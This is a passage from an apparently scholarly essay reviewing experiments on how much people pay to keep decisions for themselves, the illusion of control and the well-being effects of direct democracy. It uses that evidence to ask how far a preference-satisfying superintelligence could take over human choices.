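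The premium looks less impressive given how little money participants lost by keeping too many choices. The experimenters paid them the average result of ten randomly chosen trials, so the loss was only about 70 pence per person in total. The task was also dull, and some people may have preferred clicking to delegating, which meant watching a message for about two seconds while the algorithm "chose".

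A more serious problem is that participants may not have trusted the success rates on the screen. The experimenters asked them to estimate their own accuracy, but not whether they believed those rates. Participants saw no results while they were delegating, so they couldn't check them. Someone who suspected that an "80%" algorithm was right only 60% of the time would have had a good reason to keep the choice, and her suspicion would count as part of her premium.

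Even so, this experiment comes closer than the others to the situation of having an AI adviser. It suggests that people will pay for control even when there is no human rival who might overrule or outshine them. No participant had a human adviser, so the experiment can't show whether people would pay more or less to keep a decision from a machine than from a person. The algorithm also wasn't much like a current AI system, which can explain its advice, answer questions and build up a record that the user can check.

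### Who switches off the air conditioning?

Korting's own experiment has no delegate. Electricity companies pay households for permission to turn off their air conditioners when the grid is under strain. A consulting firm's survey of 32 such programmes found that, on average, only 9.4% of eligible households took part.

Korting compares two contracts. Under both, an hour of cooling costs 75 cents on a normal day. On one day in ten, when power is short, the price rises to $3.35 under the first contract, and the company turns the air conditioner off under the second. A household that values an hour of cooling at $3 would turn the air conditioner off at $3.35, so it gets the same cooling and pays the same amount under either contract. The only difference is whether the household or the company turns off the air conditioner. A household that prefers the first contract has a procedural preference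 in the sense used in the earlier sections.

Korting reproduced this choice in a laboratory, with time in place of cooling. Participants earned $1 for each word they found in a word-search puzzle. They had 30 seconds and could pay for 60. She then offered them gambles in which they would either lose the chance to buy the extra time or be able to buy it cheaply. For each gamble, she asked what fixed price they would accept for the extra time to avoid the gamble.

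With the household's numbers, where the extra time is worth $3 to someone, the low price is 75 cents and the chance of losing the option is 10%, Korting's benchmark is 0.9 × $0.75 + 0.1 × $3, or about 98 cents. That is the highest fixed price a person who doesn't care about either risk or control should accept, and anything she would pay above it may be a premium for control. But people tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which would make them overpay to avoid any 10% risk, so Korting's preferred estimates use a higher benchmark to allow for this.

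Korting found an average premium of 9% to 32% over the benchmark, and 76% of participants had a positive premium. The premium rose almost in proportion to both the stakes and the probability of losing control, which agrees with the Zurich finding that people pay a percentage. It can't come from distrust of a delegate, because the experiment had no delegate. But the reasons participants gave for their choices were consistent with overestimating the value of the option to buy more time. That is a mistake about results, so some of the premium may reflect overconfidence and not a liking for choosing.

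The result also can't explain by itself why so few households sign up. Surveys find that people dislike being controlled, but also that they don't trust energy companies, and distrust is a good instrumental reason to keep control.

### How far the figures reach

In all these experiments, many people give up some money to keep a decision, even after the researchers have tried to account for their beliefs. The amount varies more. Most estimates fall between about 8% and 32% of what people could expect for themselves, and the estimate from the algorithm experiment is well above that. The saver who gives up $1,000 a year from an adviser's $5,000 is asking for 25% more than her own funds earn before she will hand over the choice. That is more than the average principal in Zurich asked for, but not unusually so.

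The participants were mostly university students or people whom universities had recruited, and the sums were small. In Zurich, 100 points were worth 6 Swiss francs, so a premium of 20 points cost a principal 1.20 francs, and only one of the ten games counted for payment. People may be much more careful with a year's income than with a franc, and so give up a smaller share of it to keep a decision. They may also give up a larger share, if they care much more about who chooses their job than about who runs a game about imaginary projects.

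Evidence from outside the laboratory involves larger sums but is harder to interpret. Bartling and colleagues cite research showing that entrepreneurs and scientists accept lower earnings over many years for more independence at work. But an entrepreneur may also overestimate how well her business will do, and nobody has measured how much she would value the same income without the business.

The experiments also measured how much people would give up to keep one decision at a time, so we can't simply multiply the results to estimate the value of keeping many. Someone who hands over a choice between two shapes still runs the rest of her life. Handing over a thousand decisions could be more than a thousand times as bad for her if she values being in charge of her life as a whole, or less than that if she values only having some decisions of her own.

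The most important limit of these experiments, when applied to a superintelligence, is that the delegates were not much better than the participants, and none offered a result ten times as good. In Game 1, even an agent certain to succeed would have earned the principal 190 points, 40% more than the 136 she could expect by deciding herself. In Game 5, the most generous of the Zurich games, the advantage was about 59%. A perfect algorithm that charged no fee would have doubled a participant's expected winnings on the shapes.

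If people want a proportional premium, as the Zurich and word-search experiments suggest, such a choice would be easy. A person who wants 17% more before giving up a decision will give it up for ten times as much, and the participants in Delaware mostly stopped keeping the decision once the gap in probabilities passed 20 points. But researchers have measured the premium only for small improvements, and some people may have decisions they wouldn't give up for anything.

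## What do people want when they want to decide?

Experimenters can measure how much someone will give up to keep a decision, called the control premium, without learning why she wants to keep it. A saver who turns down a better adviser could have any of four motives, and each would produce the same premium.

She may want *independence*, which means that no other person's will settles what happens to her. If part of the money belongs to her husband, she may like deciding for him too, which is a wish for *power*. She may want *self-reliance*, which means seeing her own decision take effect, whether the alternative is a person, a program or the toss of a coin. Or she may want *authorship*, which means that the result is her own work, even if it would have been the same without her.

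To find out which it is, we can change her situation one step at a time. If we replace the adviser with a program that follows a fixed rule, nobody else's will is involved, so a saver who only wanted independence should stop paying. If we then move her husband's money into a separate account, a saver who only wanted power should stop paying. A saver who still pays wants self-reliance or authorship. To tell these apart, we can have her draw up a list of funds and then have the adviser produce an identical one. The bank will buy the same funds either way, so if she pays it to use her list, she wants authorship.

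### Putting a program in the agent's place

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, made the first two of these changes. They repeated the Zurich delegation game with 274 student principals in France and Japan, and measured the premium as Bartling and colleagues had. They varied who would run the project if the principal handed it over.

Some principals faced another participant, as in Zurich. Others faced a computer program that always picked version A, the one that usually pays the agent more, and drew its effort at random from 0 to 100. The rest faced the same program, but a participant who had no say collected the agent's earnings. The principals knew how the program worked.

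If the agent is a program and no other person is involved, the principal isn't subject to anyone's will and has no power over anybody, so Ferreira and colleagues attribute her whole premium to self-reliance. When a passive participant collects the program's earnings, the principal's decision affects that person too, and any increase in the premium measures the wish for power. When the agent is human, delegating would also subject the principal to his choices, so any further increase measures the wish for independence.

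The table gives the average premium in points, adjusted for differences between participants such as gender and field of study. A hundred points were worth €2.50 in France and 300 yen in Japan.

| Who decides if the principal delegates | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| The program, with a passive participant collecting the earnings | 42.4 | 31.4 |
| The program alone | 36.5 | 40.9 |

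Ferreira and colleagues expected all three motives to matter, but only self-reliance was positive and statistically significant in either country. In France, power added 5.9 points and independence subtracted 1.1, but neither effect was statistically significant. In Japan, both effects were negative, at −9.5 and −12.1 points, but significant only by a loose standard. Japanese principals wanted about twice as much to hand the project to a program as to a person.

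Dislike of the program's randomness does not seem to explain the premium. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with another 172 principals, some of whom faced a program that chose the same effort 95% of the time. The premium was not significantly lower with this program in Osaka, and in Rennes it was, if anything, higher.

Two other problems are harder to dismiss. Each group had only 41 to 58 principals, and judging by the standard errors, the French results are still compatible with an independence motive worth about 12 points, a third as much as self-reliance. The estimate of self-reliance also includes any mistakes principals made, because it is the premium that remains when nobody else is involved. But principals' scores on a reasoning test didn't predict their premiums, which suggests that they weren't just confused.

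But the Zurich finding that people pay more for control when interests are aligned also held when there was only the program and no agent. Korting's fairness explanation can't account for this, since there was nobody to treat badly. The rule of thumb of demanding as much effort as you would make yourself could still explain it.

### An auction that points to independence

Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They look at whose preferences a result depends on, which may not be those of the person who takes the final action. By their definitions, you have freedom if your outcome would have been different had you wanted something different. You have power if someone else's outcome depends in this way on what you want, and you face interference if yours depends on what someone else wants. Wanting independence, in the sense used above, means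 disliking interference.

In their experiment, a player bids in an auction for the right to choose between two alternatives, and if she doesn't get it, the other player chooses. In the main version, as Ferreira and colleagues describe it, each player knows which alternative pays her more, and either one is equally likely to pay the other player well. Suppose her better alternative pays 100 and the worse one nothing. If the other player chooses, she has an even chance of getting the 100, so the right is worth 50 to her if she cares only about average earnings.

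A cautious player would bid more than that to avoid the risk. Neri and Rommeswinkel therefore measured attitudes to risk in a separate game and compared the bids those attitudes implied with the bids players made. On average, players valued the right for its own sake at about 20% of the difference between the best and worst payoffs, or 20 in this example.

Neri and Rommeswinkel also varied how much freedom, power and protection from interference came with the right to decide. Dislike of interference best explained the bids for it from 56% to 77% of players, depending on the treatment and the statistical model. There was only weak evidence that players wanted freedom or power.

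Power mattered little in both experiments, but the results for independence differed. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the reason may be the distinction between carrying out a decision and being able to make one. In the delegation game, a principal writes down her project and her effort before she learns whose choices will count. She may then care so much about carrying out her plan that independence hardly matters. In the auction, players bid before they choose, so they have less of a plan to carry out.

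The delegation game may also make being subject to someone else less unpleasant, because the principal sets a minimum effort and so hands over the project only on her own terms. A player who loses the auction has no such protection. Finally, Neri and Rommeswinkel compared only freedom, power and interference, so if some players mainly wanted to put their own choice into effect, the analysis couldn't have identified that as a separate motive. One could test these explanations by having the same people play both games, with a program replacing the other player half the time.

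### Power and authorship

Neither experiment gave people much opportunity to enjoy power. Pikulina and Tergiman (2017), in *Preferences for Power*, designed a game that did, and found that a substantial fraction of people accept lower payoffs to determine what others get, with no other benefit to themselves. The published version (2020) adds that people value power more when they determine others' outcomes directly, and that its value depends on how much discretion they have and on their relationship to the other person.

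This need not conflict with the results from France and Japan. A principal in the delegation game had little discretion, because she could choose only a version of the project and an effort level, and using either to help or harm a stranger would usually have cost her money. The averages may also hide people who like power, since the average could be close to zero if some principals would pay for power over a passive participant and others would pay to avoid the responsibility.

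Testing for authorship requires a situation where the person's decision can't change the result. Lübbecke and Schnedler (2019), in *Don't Patronize Me! An Experiment on Preferences for Authorship*, created one with a logic puzzle that looks hard but is easy. After a participant submitted her answer, an observer who didn't know whether it was right could pay to replace it with the correct solution. She then learned whether her answer was right and decided whether she would pay €0.10 to make her own answer count if the observer had replaced it.

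Someone who had solved the puzzle would get the same bonus either way, and insisting on her answer wouldn't change the observer's pay, so she couldn't use it to punish him. Even so, about a fifth of those who had solved it insisted, and they were willing to pay €2.10 on average, about 26% of the bonus. To check how many people would pay for nothing by mistake, Lübbecke and Schnedler also had participants choose between two identical lists of coins for their payout, one of which cost €0.10. Significantly more people insisted on their own answer than chose the list with the fee.

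About 25% of solvers insisted when the observer would find out whether they had. The share was the same when he would also find out that their answer was right, so they weren't insisting to prove their competence. When he would learn only whether the answer was right, about 14% insisted, which was still more than mistakes could account for. Lübbecke and Schnedler conclude that some people want to show others that they did it themselves, and that some want to have done it themselves even if nobody finds out.

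The instructions may have encouraged people to insist, because they used German words meaning "interference" for what the observer did and "resist" for how the solver could respond. And about four in five solvers wouldn't pay even ten cents. The wish for authorship seems uncommon but fairly strong in those who have it. It may also account for part of what Ferreira and colleagues call self-reliance, since a principal facing only a program could be paying for authorship or for self-reliance.

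### Do people dislike being controlled?

People's reactions to restrictions may also show that they want to decide. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) studied this with a game in which an agent has 120 units of money and chooses how many to give to a principal, who receives two units for each one given. Before the agent chooses, the principal can require him to give at least 10 or leave the amount entirely to him. In the experiment, 57% of agents gave less when the principal set a minimum, and principals earned more by leaving agents free. *Third-Party vs. Second-Party Control* (Burdin, Halliday and Landini, 2015) later adapted the game.

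An agent might give less because he resents losing some of his freedom, or because he wants to punish the principal for not trusting him. To separate autonomy from reciprocity, Burdin and colleagues ran a version in which a neutral third party, who received a flat fee, decided whether to set the minimum. If agents disliked the restriction itself, it shouldn't have mattered who imposed it. But 42.1% of the 38 agents gave less than they would have given freely when the principal imposed the minimum, compared with 3.8% of 53 agents when the third party did. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about seeking autonomy were no more likely to react badly to the minimum.

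When agents faced a minimum, they gave similar amounts whether the principal or a third party had set it. When they were free to choose, they gave more if the principal had left them free than if the third party had. So at least part of what looks like anger at control may be gratitude for being trusted.

Burdin and colleagues conclude that reciprocity, not a preference for autonomy, drives the reaction in this game. But agents could react only by giving the principal less. When a third party had set the minimum, that would have hurt a principal who hadn't imposed it, so even an agent who hated the restriction had a good reason to put up with it. Agents also couldn't pay to remove the minimum, so the experiment doesn't measure how much they would have given up to be free of it.

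### Pairs that agree and pairs that argue

The premium can also depend on how people get on with someone they share a decision with. Buffat and colleagues had some principals play in pairs, and afterwards asked all the partners whether they had felt excluded or had given up at some point. The 21 pairs in which both partners answered no to both questions had an average premium of 8.6%, compared with 38.7% for the other nine pairs and 17.0% for individuals. Partners in those nine pairs also agreed less often in their first proposals, and a third of them confirmed a proposal without first discussing it, compared with about a tenth in the other pairs.

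These results fit several explanations. Someone who has just given way to her partner may want independence, and so not want to give way to a stranger as well. Partners who talk everything through may care less about carrying out the plan because it doesn't belong to either of them in particular. Or partners who cooperate well may be better at working out the right minimum, in which case some of the premium that individuals seem to place on control comes from mistakes. Nine pairs are too few to choose between these explanations. The partners also answered the questions after the experiment, so wanting control may have caused the arguments and not the other way round.

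### When the other decider is a machine

None of these experiments involved a machine more capable than the participants, so we can only infer how they apply to a superintelligence that satisfies preferences. The four motives seem likely to lead to quite different results.

The wish for independence might fade if the system serves only the saver. It buys the funds that suit her preferences, and would have bought others if she had wanted something else. On Neri and Rommeswinkel's definitions, she then has freedom and faces no interference, though she hasn't decided anything. Whether living under even a benevolent ruler is a form of domination is a separate question. If the system serves many people, however, what it does for her depends partly on what they want, and she might feel that her neighbours are interfering in her life through the system.

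It's also unclear whether people would see such a machine as having no will of its own. Neri and Rommeswinkel cite an experiment by Butler and Miller (2016), in which people demanded more compensation to trust someone who could foresee the consequences of his actions and cared about them than to trust a random device. A superintelligence would foresee consequences better than any human, but it would care about them only on behalf of the people it serves. The third-party experiment gives some reason to expect people to retaliate less against a machine that controls them but has nothing to gain from doing so.

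The wish for power wouldn't fade if a superintelligence made the decisions, because that wish doesn't depend on who would decide otherwise. A saver loses her say over her husband's investments whether a machine or another person takes them over. But her husband may not want her to decide for him, so a system that counts everyone's preferences would have to weigh her wish for power against his wish for independence. Some people who dislike taking orders from other people might even prefer that the machine decide for everyone.

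The wish for self-reliance should survive too, and there is some direct evidence for this. In France, the premium principals placed on keeping a decision from a program acting alone was nearly nine tenths of the premium with a human agent, and in Japan it was twice as large. Participants studied by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also gave up a great deal to keep their choices from an algorithm. People may feel differently about a far more capable system. If they don't, it won't help to assure a saver who wants self-reliance that the system has no interests of its own. She wants her own decision to take effect, and the system can satisfy that wish only by letting it take effect.

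The desire for authorship would probably be easier to satisfy. Lübbecke and Schnedler remark that people would have had no reason to send a message by insisting if the observer had been a robot, so the 14% who insisted when the observer couldn't find out are probably a better guide to how people would treat a machine. If the system would pick the same funds as the saver, it can wait for her to pick them. If she would pick worse ones, it could explain enough for her to find the better ones herself, though with enough help she may no longer think of the list as hers.

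## Does the wish for control rest on an illusion?

A saver may want to pick her own funds only because she mistakenly thinks they do better when she picks them. In that case her goal is money, and a preference-satisfying superintelligence could buy better funds, give her the higher return and treat her wish to choose as an error. If most people's wish for control were like hers, the system could take over nearly every decision without going against anything they want.

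### Langer's lottery tickets

The best-known evidence for this kind of error comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer. In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), she argued that people become too confident about a game of chance when it resembles a game of skill, for instance because they get to choose, take an active part, compete or know the materials well.

Clark and Wohl (2021) describe Langer's most famous experiment in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*. Office workers could buy a $1 lottery ticket, a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven buyers picked their own card, and the experimenter gave each of the other 26 a card matching one that somebody had picked. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back and let people name their price. Those who had picked their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others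 asked for $1.96, although every ticket was equally likely to win.

Another of her experiments is closer to the saver's refusal of a better adviser. Participants had a ticket with three numbers, which they learned either over several days or all at once. Langer then offered to exchange it for a ticket in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. The gradual learners were also more confident that their original ticket would win.

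### What the resale price measures

Presson (1997), in *The multidimensionality of illusory judgments*, points out that Langer never asked participants how much control they thought they had. She inferred it from things like the price they wanted for a ticket. Her definition of the illusion requires that people's confidence exceed the true odds, but she didn't check whether it did. She only compared groups, and a difference between two groups doesn't show that either is wrong.

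Presson gives the example of a rigged coin-guessing task by Langer and Roth (1975). Participants whose correct guesses came mostly in the first half expected to get 54 of the next 100 right, compared with 51 for those whose correct guesses were evenly spread and 49 for those whose correct guesses came late. When other researchers repeated the task and compared the estimates with 50, the early winners' estimate wasn't significantly too high, but the late winners' estimate was significantly too low.

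Presson and Benassi (1996) then combined the existing experiments in a meta-analysis. According to Presson, the effects were smaller when researchers measured people's sense of control directly than when they measured it indirectly. Presson attributes the difference to direct questions reminding people that the game is a matter of chance. Another possibility is that indirect measures, such as resale prices, also reflect other motives.

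The people who chose their own tickets in Langer's study may have asked more for them for reasons other than an illusion of control. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, suggest that they may have liked the player on their card, or expected to regret selling a winning ticket more if they had picked it themselves. Clark and Wohl add that people may feel a chosen ticket is more their own, or get more pleasure from a win they brought about. And since participants named their own price, some may have asked for more as a bargaining tactic.

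Liking a certain player is a preference about the result, so an adviser who knew about it could hand you the right card. Enjoying a win more because you chose the card is a preference about the procedure, and no adviser can satisfy it by choosing for you. If that enjoyment explains part of the gap between $1.96 and $8.67, Langer's experiment is partly evidence that people value choosing for its own sake, though it is usually cited as evidence of an error.

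A later meta-analysis, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013), found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is moderate to large. But the measures varied so much that they may not reflect a single phenomenon. Presson had already found signs of this. He asked 91 students to guess coin tosses, try to influence dice by concentrating, and judge how far pressing a key controlled a light. Students who were optimistic about the coin tended to be optimistic about the dice, but neither kind of optimism was clearly related to overestimating the effect of the key. A single short task therefore can't show how prone a person is to the illusion of control in general. This is a reason for caution about experiments that measure the control premium and use such a task to rule out the illusion.

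### Errors in both directions

The psychologist Suzanne Thompson and her colleagues explained the illusion as a side effect of a useful rule of thumb, which they call the control heuristic. According to *Illusions of Control*, people estimate their control by considering whether they intended the result and whether their action was connected to it. This should work well in most of life. When I mean to boil water and turn on the stove, my intention and the visible connection are good evidence that I caused the boiling. But the rule misleads a lottery player, who also intends to win and does something connected to winning when she picks a ticket.

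The same rule could lead people to underestimate their control when their actions work slowly or out of sight. Thompson's *Illusions of control, underestimations, and accuracy* lists influences on people's judgments of control, including their mood, how much they need the result, and whether the situation emphasises success or failure. Some of these could also lower a person's estimate of their control.

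Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, suggest a simpler explanation, that people estimate their control imperfectly. People who have no control can only err by guessing too high. Suppose half of a group correctly say they have none and the other half guess 20%. The group's average is 10%, which looks like an illusion of control, though half are right and the rest may just be bad at guessing. People who have a lot of control have much more room to guess too low.

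In one of their tasks, which Collins describes in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, participants clicked a mouse to try to change the colour of a screen. They overestimated their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, underestimated it at 85%, and were accurate at 100%. Other researchers have accused Gino of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her co-authors report on their joint work, Moore writes that Gino handled all the data files for this paper. He adds that a direct replication of the second of its three studies largely reproduced the original results.

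This complicates the idea that people want control because they overestimate how much they have. In most decisions people care about, such as where to live or whom to marry, their choice makes a large difference. If they underestimate that difference, correcting the error would make them want control of these decisions more. But a person can have a lot of influence over a result without choosing better than someone else would. She could underestimate how much her choice of treatment affects her health and still overestimate how well she chooses compared with a doctor. Only the second error is relevant to whether she should hand the decision over.

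### Does choosing make people feel luckier?

Klusowski and colleagues tested Langer's claim about choice in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data, and expected to confirm the claim.

Their first seven experiments used small lotteries. In one, participants either chose three numbers from one to six or had a computer assign them, then rated their chances of winning on a nine-point scale. Choosers averaged 5.49 and the others 5.45. In another, participants could bet any part of a 50-cent bonus on a single number, and both groups bet 21 cents. The results were similar when the odds of winning were hard to calculate or unknown. In two more experiments, participants picked or were given one of several identical-looking chocolates, and choosing didn't make them expect to like theirs more.

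A measure that never changes may be insensitive, so Klusowski and colleagues ran two experiments in which choosing sometimes improved the odds. In one, some participants had a 35% chance of winning with any of the six numbers, and choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents. For others, the chances ranged from 10% to 60% depending on the number, so choosers could pick the best one. These choosers bet 25 cents, and non-choosers bet 20. In this experiment, being able to choose raised bets only when it improved the odds.

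An effect finally appeared when researchers asked participants for exact probabilities. A computer hid $1 in one of two, three or four boxes, and participants either chose a box or were given one at random. With three boxes, those who chose put their chances of winning at 35.6% on average, and those given a box put theirs at 32.1%. Four experiments of this kind all found a gap in that direction, though between 76% and 85% of participants gave the correct probability.

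Klusowski and colleagues realised that such a gap can appear even if choosing changes nobody's mind. Suppose one person in ten believes the middle box has a 60% chance and the other two have 20% each, while everyone else gives each box a third. If people can choose, the believers all take the middle box, and choosers' average estimate for their own box is 36%. If a computer assigns the boxes, the believers get the middle one only a third of the time, and the average is 33.3%. Choosing raises the average by letting believers have the box they already favoured.

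Their last two experiments tested this by asking some participants for their estimates before anyone had a box. If choosing creates an illusion, people should give their favourite box a higher chance after choosing than before. Instead, the average estimate for the box each person thought most likely was 39.9% before choosing and 38.4% after in one experiment, and 38.0% and 37.3% in the other. Neither difference was significant. Before they had a box, 33% of participants in one experiment and 26% in the other already thought the boxes had different chances, although the instructions told them otherwise.

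### Replies and a replication

Clark and Wohl accept that choosing by itself has very little effect, but they ask whether Klusowski and colleagues attacked a straw man. People who buy lottery tickets often choose a birthday because it seems special, or avoid 1-2-3-4-5-6 because they wrongly think it less likely to win. Clark and Wohl think choice is one of several things that can strengthen a nearly magical belief that a game involves more than chance. They also note that, decades earlier, the gambling researcher Robert Ladouceur and his team had trouble reproducing Langer's effects.

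*The deployment of personal luck* (2002) offers some contrary evidence. It reports three studies of games of chance in which having a choice made people feel both luckier and more likely to win. Participants also acted as though they could pass their luck on to a wheel of fortune. A belief in personal luck could by itself make people more confident when they choose, if those who feel lucky think they pick lucky options. But participants in the studies of boxes weren't asked about luck, so those studies don't rule out a small effect among people who believe in it.

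In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the last of the 17 experiments, this time with 3,064 participants. The share of people who gave the three boxes unequal chances was 22.0% among those who had chosen a box, 22.2% among those given one at random and 20.7% among those who didn't have one yet. Their analysis favoured no effect of choice over an effect by 50 to 1 when they compared choosers with people given a random box, and by 22 to 1 when they compared choosers with people who had no box yet.

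General superstition predicted the false beliefs much better. Monson and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with statements such as that their birthday affects their destiny. Those who agreed more were more likely to think the boxes were unequal, as were people with more symptoms of problem gambling. This kind of superstition doesn't involve control, since people don't choose their birthdays.

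The replication is limited because the prize was $1, each person played once, and the estimates had to add up to 100%, which may have hinted at the right answer. Neither team tested whether active involvement or competition creates an illusion of control, so Langer could still be right that they do. This matters for premium experiments in which the person who keeps control also rolls the dice, since rolling is a form of active involvement.

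### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to discredit a desire or belief by explaining where it came from. Here the argument would be that people want to decide for themselves because they expect to do better, that they won't do better than a superintelligence, and that the superintelligence can therefore ignore their wish.

The final step is sound for a wish that depends entirely on the mistake. On Russell's definition, described earlier, preferences are about lotteries over complete futures. A saver who wants only money prefers a future in which the adviser chooses and she earns $5,000 to one in which she chooses and earns $4,000. If she wants to choose because she expects $5,500 from her own funds, she has misjudged which future her choice leads to. A system that buys the better funds gives her the future she prefers, even if she protests at the time.

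A wish that began with a mistake may not itself be a mistake. A man might start choosing his own lottery numbers because he thinks it improves his odds, then learn that it doesn't, and keep playing his children's birthdays because he likes to. The false belief explains how the habit started, but the habit no longer depends on it. To debunk a wish like his, one would have to show that the person would give it up after learning the odds.

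Teaching people the odds isn't a perfect test either. Clark and Wohl describe a study by Williams and Connolly of a university statistics course that included the mathematics of gambling. The students did better on the final test but didn't gamble any less. They may have known the odds and gambled for fun, or they may have understood the mathematics in the exam and forgotten it when they gambled. A preference-satisfying system that told a saver the truth and saw her keep choosing for herself would face the same ambiguity, though it might be better at telling the two explanations apart.

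The experiments by Klusowski and colleagues only partly weaken the debunker's claim about causes. They show that choosing rarely makes people think their odds are better, but not that people who want to choose have accurate beliefs. Someone who already thinks the middle box is lucky has a bad reason to want to choose. The debunker's argument is the same whether the false belief came before the choice or after it.

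Their chocolate experiment even suggests that choice as such has little appeal. A third group of 152 people could either pick one of the identical-looking chocolates or have one picked for them, and 69% preferred not to pick. This group had no false belief that would make them want to choose. The people who gave up money to choose between coloured shapes, by contrast, had been looking for a rule. Perhaps people want to choose only where they think there is something to get right. Picking a chocolate also takes effort and tells the picker nothing about herself, so I wouldn't infer much about jobs or medical treatments from this result.

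### Separating the parts

When studies measure how much people want control, the result can combine a false belief about the odds, overconfidence in their own skill, and whatever wish for control would remain without those errors. These parts matter differently to a system that tries to satisfy people's preferences.

Suppose our saver's funds will earn $4,000. She expects an extra $100 because she thinks she is lucky and another $600 because she overrates her skill, and she would give up $700 just to be the one who chooses. She will turn down any adviser who offers less than $5,400. If she had accurate beliefs, she would accept any offer above $4,700, so a system that could earn her $5,000 would satisfy her preferences better by choosing for her. If she valued choosing at $1,200 instead of $700, her limit with accurate beliefs would be $5,200, and the system would have to leave the choice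 to her even after correcting for her errors.

The false belief about odds seems to be the smallest part of the wish for control. In the experiments with boxes, choosers overestimated their chances by 2% to 12% of the true figure on average, and only a minority of participants were wrong at all. Only one person in four or five holds the belief, so even if it were stronger with dice than with boxes, it would hardly explain why most principals in Zurich were willing to pay for control.

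Overconfidence in skill is a better explanation, because skill is often real and people can exaggerate it without believing in magic. Clark and Wohl note that poker players, sports bettors and stock traders all have some influence over their results but still tend to overestimate it. Overconfidence explains much more of the wish for control in some studies than in others. In the Delaware working paper by Owens and colleagues, it accounted for about two thirds of people's extra bets on themselves. In the algorithm experiment, allowing for people's estimates of their own accuracy reduced the premium for gains by only about a fifth. Evidence should also reduce overconfidence. A saver who has watched the system beat her for ten years will find it harder to think she is better, and if she then gives up choosing, her wish for control did rest on an illusion.

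The remainder is harder to interpret because researchers usually calculate it by subtraction. It therefore includes whatever they measure badly or forget to measure, including distrust of the delegate, fear of regret and mistakes. For example, if people underreport their confidence by a few points to avoid seeming arrogant, those points would look like a love of control.

In the authorship experiment by Lübbecke and Schnedler, the solvers who paid to make their own answer count already knew that it was right, so no false belief about luck or skill could have given them a reason to pay. This is good evidence that some people want to decide for reasons that would still hold if they knew the odds completely. But the evidence comes from a minority, and it shows a wish for authorship, which a system can often satisfy without giving up much.

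The evidence supports the view that part of the wish for control does not rest on an illusion, but it doesn't settle how large that part is or how common it is when the stakes are high. Nobody has tested this by letting people compare themselves with a better decider until they judge the difference accurately, and then measuring what they would still give up to decide for themselves.

Whether the remainder is reasonable is a separate question. If Schwarz is right that irrational preferences still count, then a saver's wish to choose counts even if she can't explain it. But she could be wrong about something other than odds or skill. She may want to choose because she expects it to make her happier, and it might not.

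## Are people better off when they decide for themselves?

Wanting to decide is different from benefiting from it. A saver who insists on picking her own funds may lie awake worrying about them. Another may gladly leave the choice to an adviser, though she would have enjoyed making it herself. Experiments on the control premium measure how much people want to decide. To find out whether deciding makes people better off, researchers have to look at other measures, such as life satisfaction or health.

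A superintelligence that aims to satisfy preferences has to count people's wish to decide for themselves even when deciding doesn't benefit them. Suppose the saver knows that choosing will make her slightly less happy every year, but she still prefers the future in which she chooses. On Russell's definition, she has ranked two complete futures, one of which includes the worry of choosing, and the system should follow her ranking. A machine built to make people as happy as possible would overrule her.

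Evidence about well-being still matters to the system that satisfies preferences, because some people want to decide only because they expect it to make them happier. If they are wrong, their wish rests on a mistake, like that of the saver who overrates her own funds. If making her own decisions protects a person's health, the system has a reason to let her make them even if she has never asked to.

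### Foreigners in Swiss cantons

Switzerland's 26 cantons give citizens very different powers to vote on laws and public spending. Frey and Stutzer rated each canton from 1 to 6 on how easily citizens can force a vote, which depends on how many signatures they need, how long they have to collect them and how much new spending triggers a referendum. Geneva scored lowest, at 1.75, and Basel-Landschaft highest, at 5.69. In interviews between 1992 and 1994, about 6,000 residents rated their satisfaction with life on a ten-point scale, and Frey and Stutzer compared these ratings with the cantons' scores.

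People in cantons with stronger rights to vote on policy were more satisfied, but that could be because votes lead to better policies. To test this, Frey and Stutzer compared citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same cantonal policies but can't vote on them. If better policies were the whole explanation, foreigners should gain as much from stronger rights as citizens do. Any extra gain for citizens would come from being able to take part.

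Citizens averaged 8.18 in cantons with weak rights and 8.40 in cantons with strong ones, while foreigners averaged 7.63 and 7.60. The gap between citizens and foreigners was 0.25 points wider where rights were strong.

After adjusting for age, income, health and other factors, Frey and Stutzer estimated that two thirds of the benefit of stronger rights came from taking part and one third from better policies. They also estimated that moving from Geneva's level of rights to Basel-Landschaft's would make a citizen about 9 percentage points more likely to report complete satisfaction, apart from any effect of policy. They note that this exceeds the 6.5-point gap between the highest and lowest income groups. But the second-highest group was 9.3 points above the lowest, so the comparison is less striking if that group is used instead.

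The extra gain for citizens is also uncertain. In the main analysis, a difference at least that large would appear by chance nearly one time in ten if there were no real difference. The evidence was somewhat stronger when Frey and Stutzer also accounted for voter turnout.

Neither turnout nor the number of votes a canton held made a detectable difference to satisfaction, except that for a given level of rights, people were slightly less satisfied where more votes were held. Frey and Stutzer conclude that people benefit more from having the right to take part than from using it. Similarly, a saver might like knowing that she could overrule her adviser, even if she never does. But a citizen with one vote among tens of thousands doesn't settle anything by herself, so whatever she gains comes from living under a certain kind of institution, which is only partly the same as deciding for herself.

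The comparison with foreigners deals with some forms of selection, because Swiss law largely determines who is a citizen and contented people can't simply choose to join the group that votes. But the comparison works only if better policies benefit both groups equally. Frey and Stutzer say they have to assume this, and they cite research that found little sign of Swiss voters suppressing minorities' rights. Even if no voter wishes foreigners harm, policy may still favor citizens, because referendums are supposed to bring policy closer to what voters want, and foreigners aren't voters. If citizens want new roads and foreign parents want language classes, more voting may produce more roads, and citizens will gain more than foreigners from the policy itself.

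### Democracy or language?

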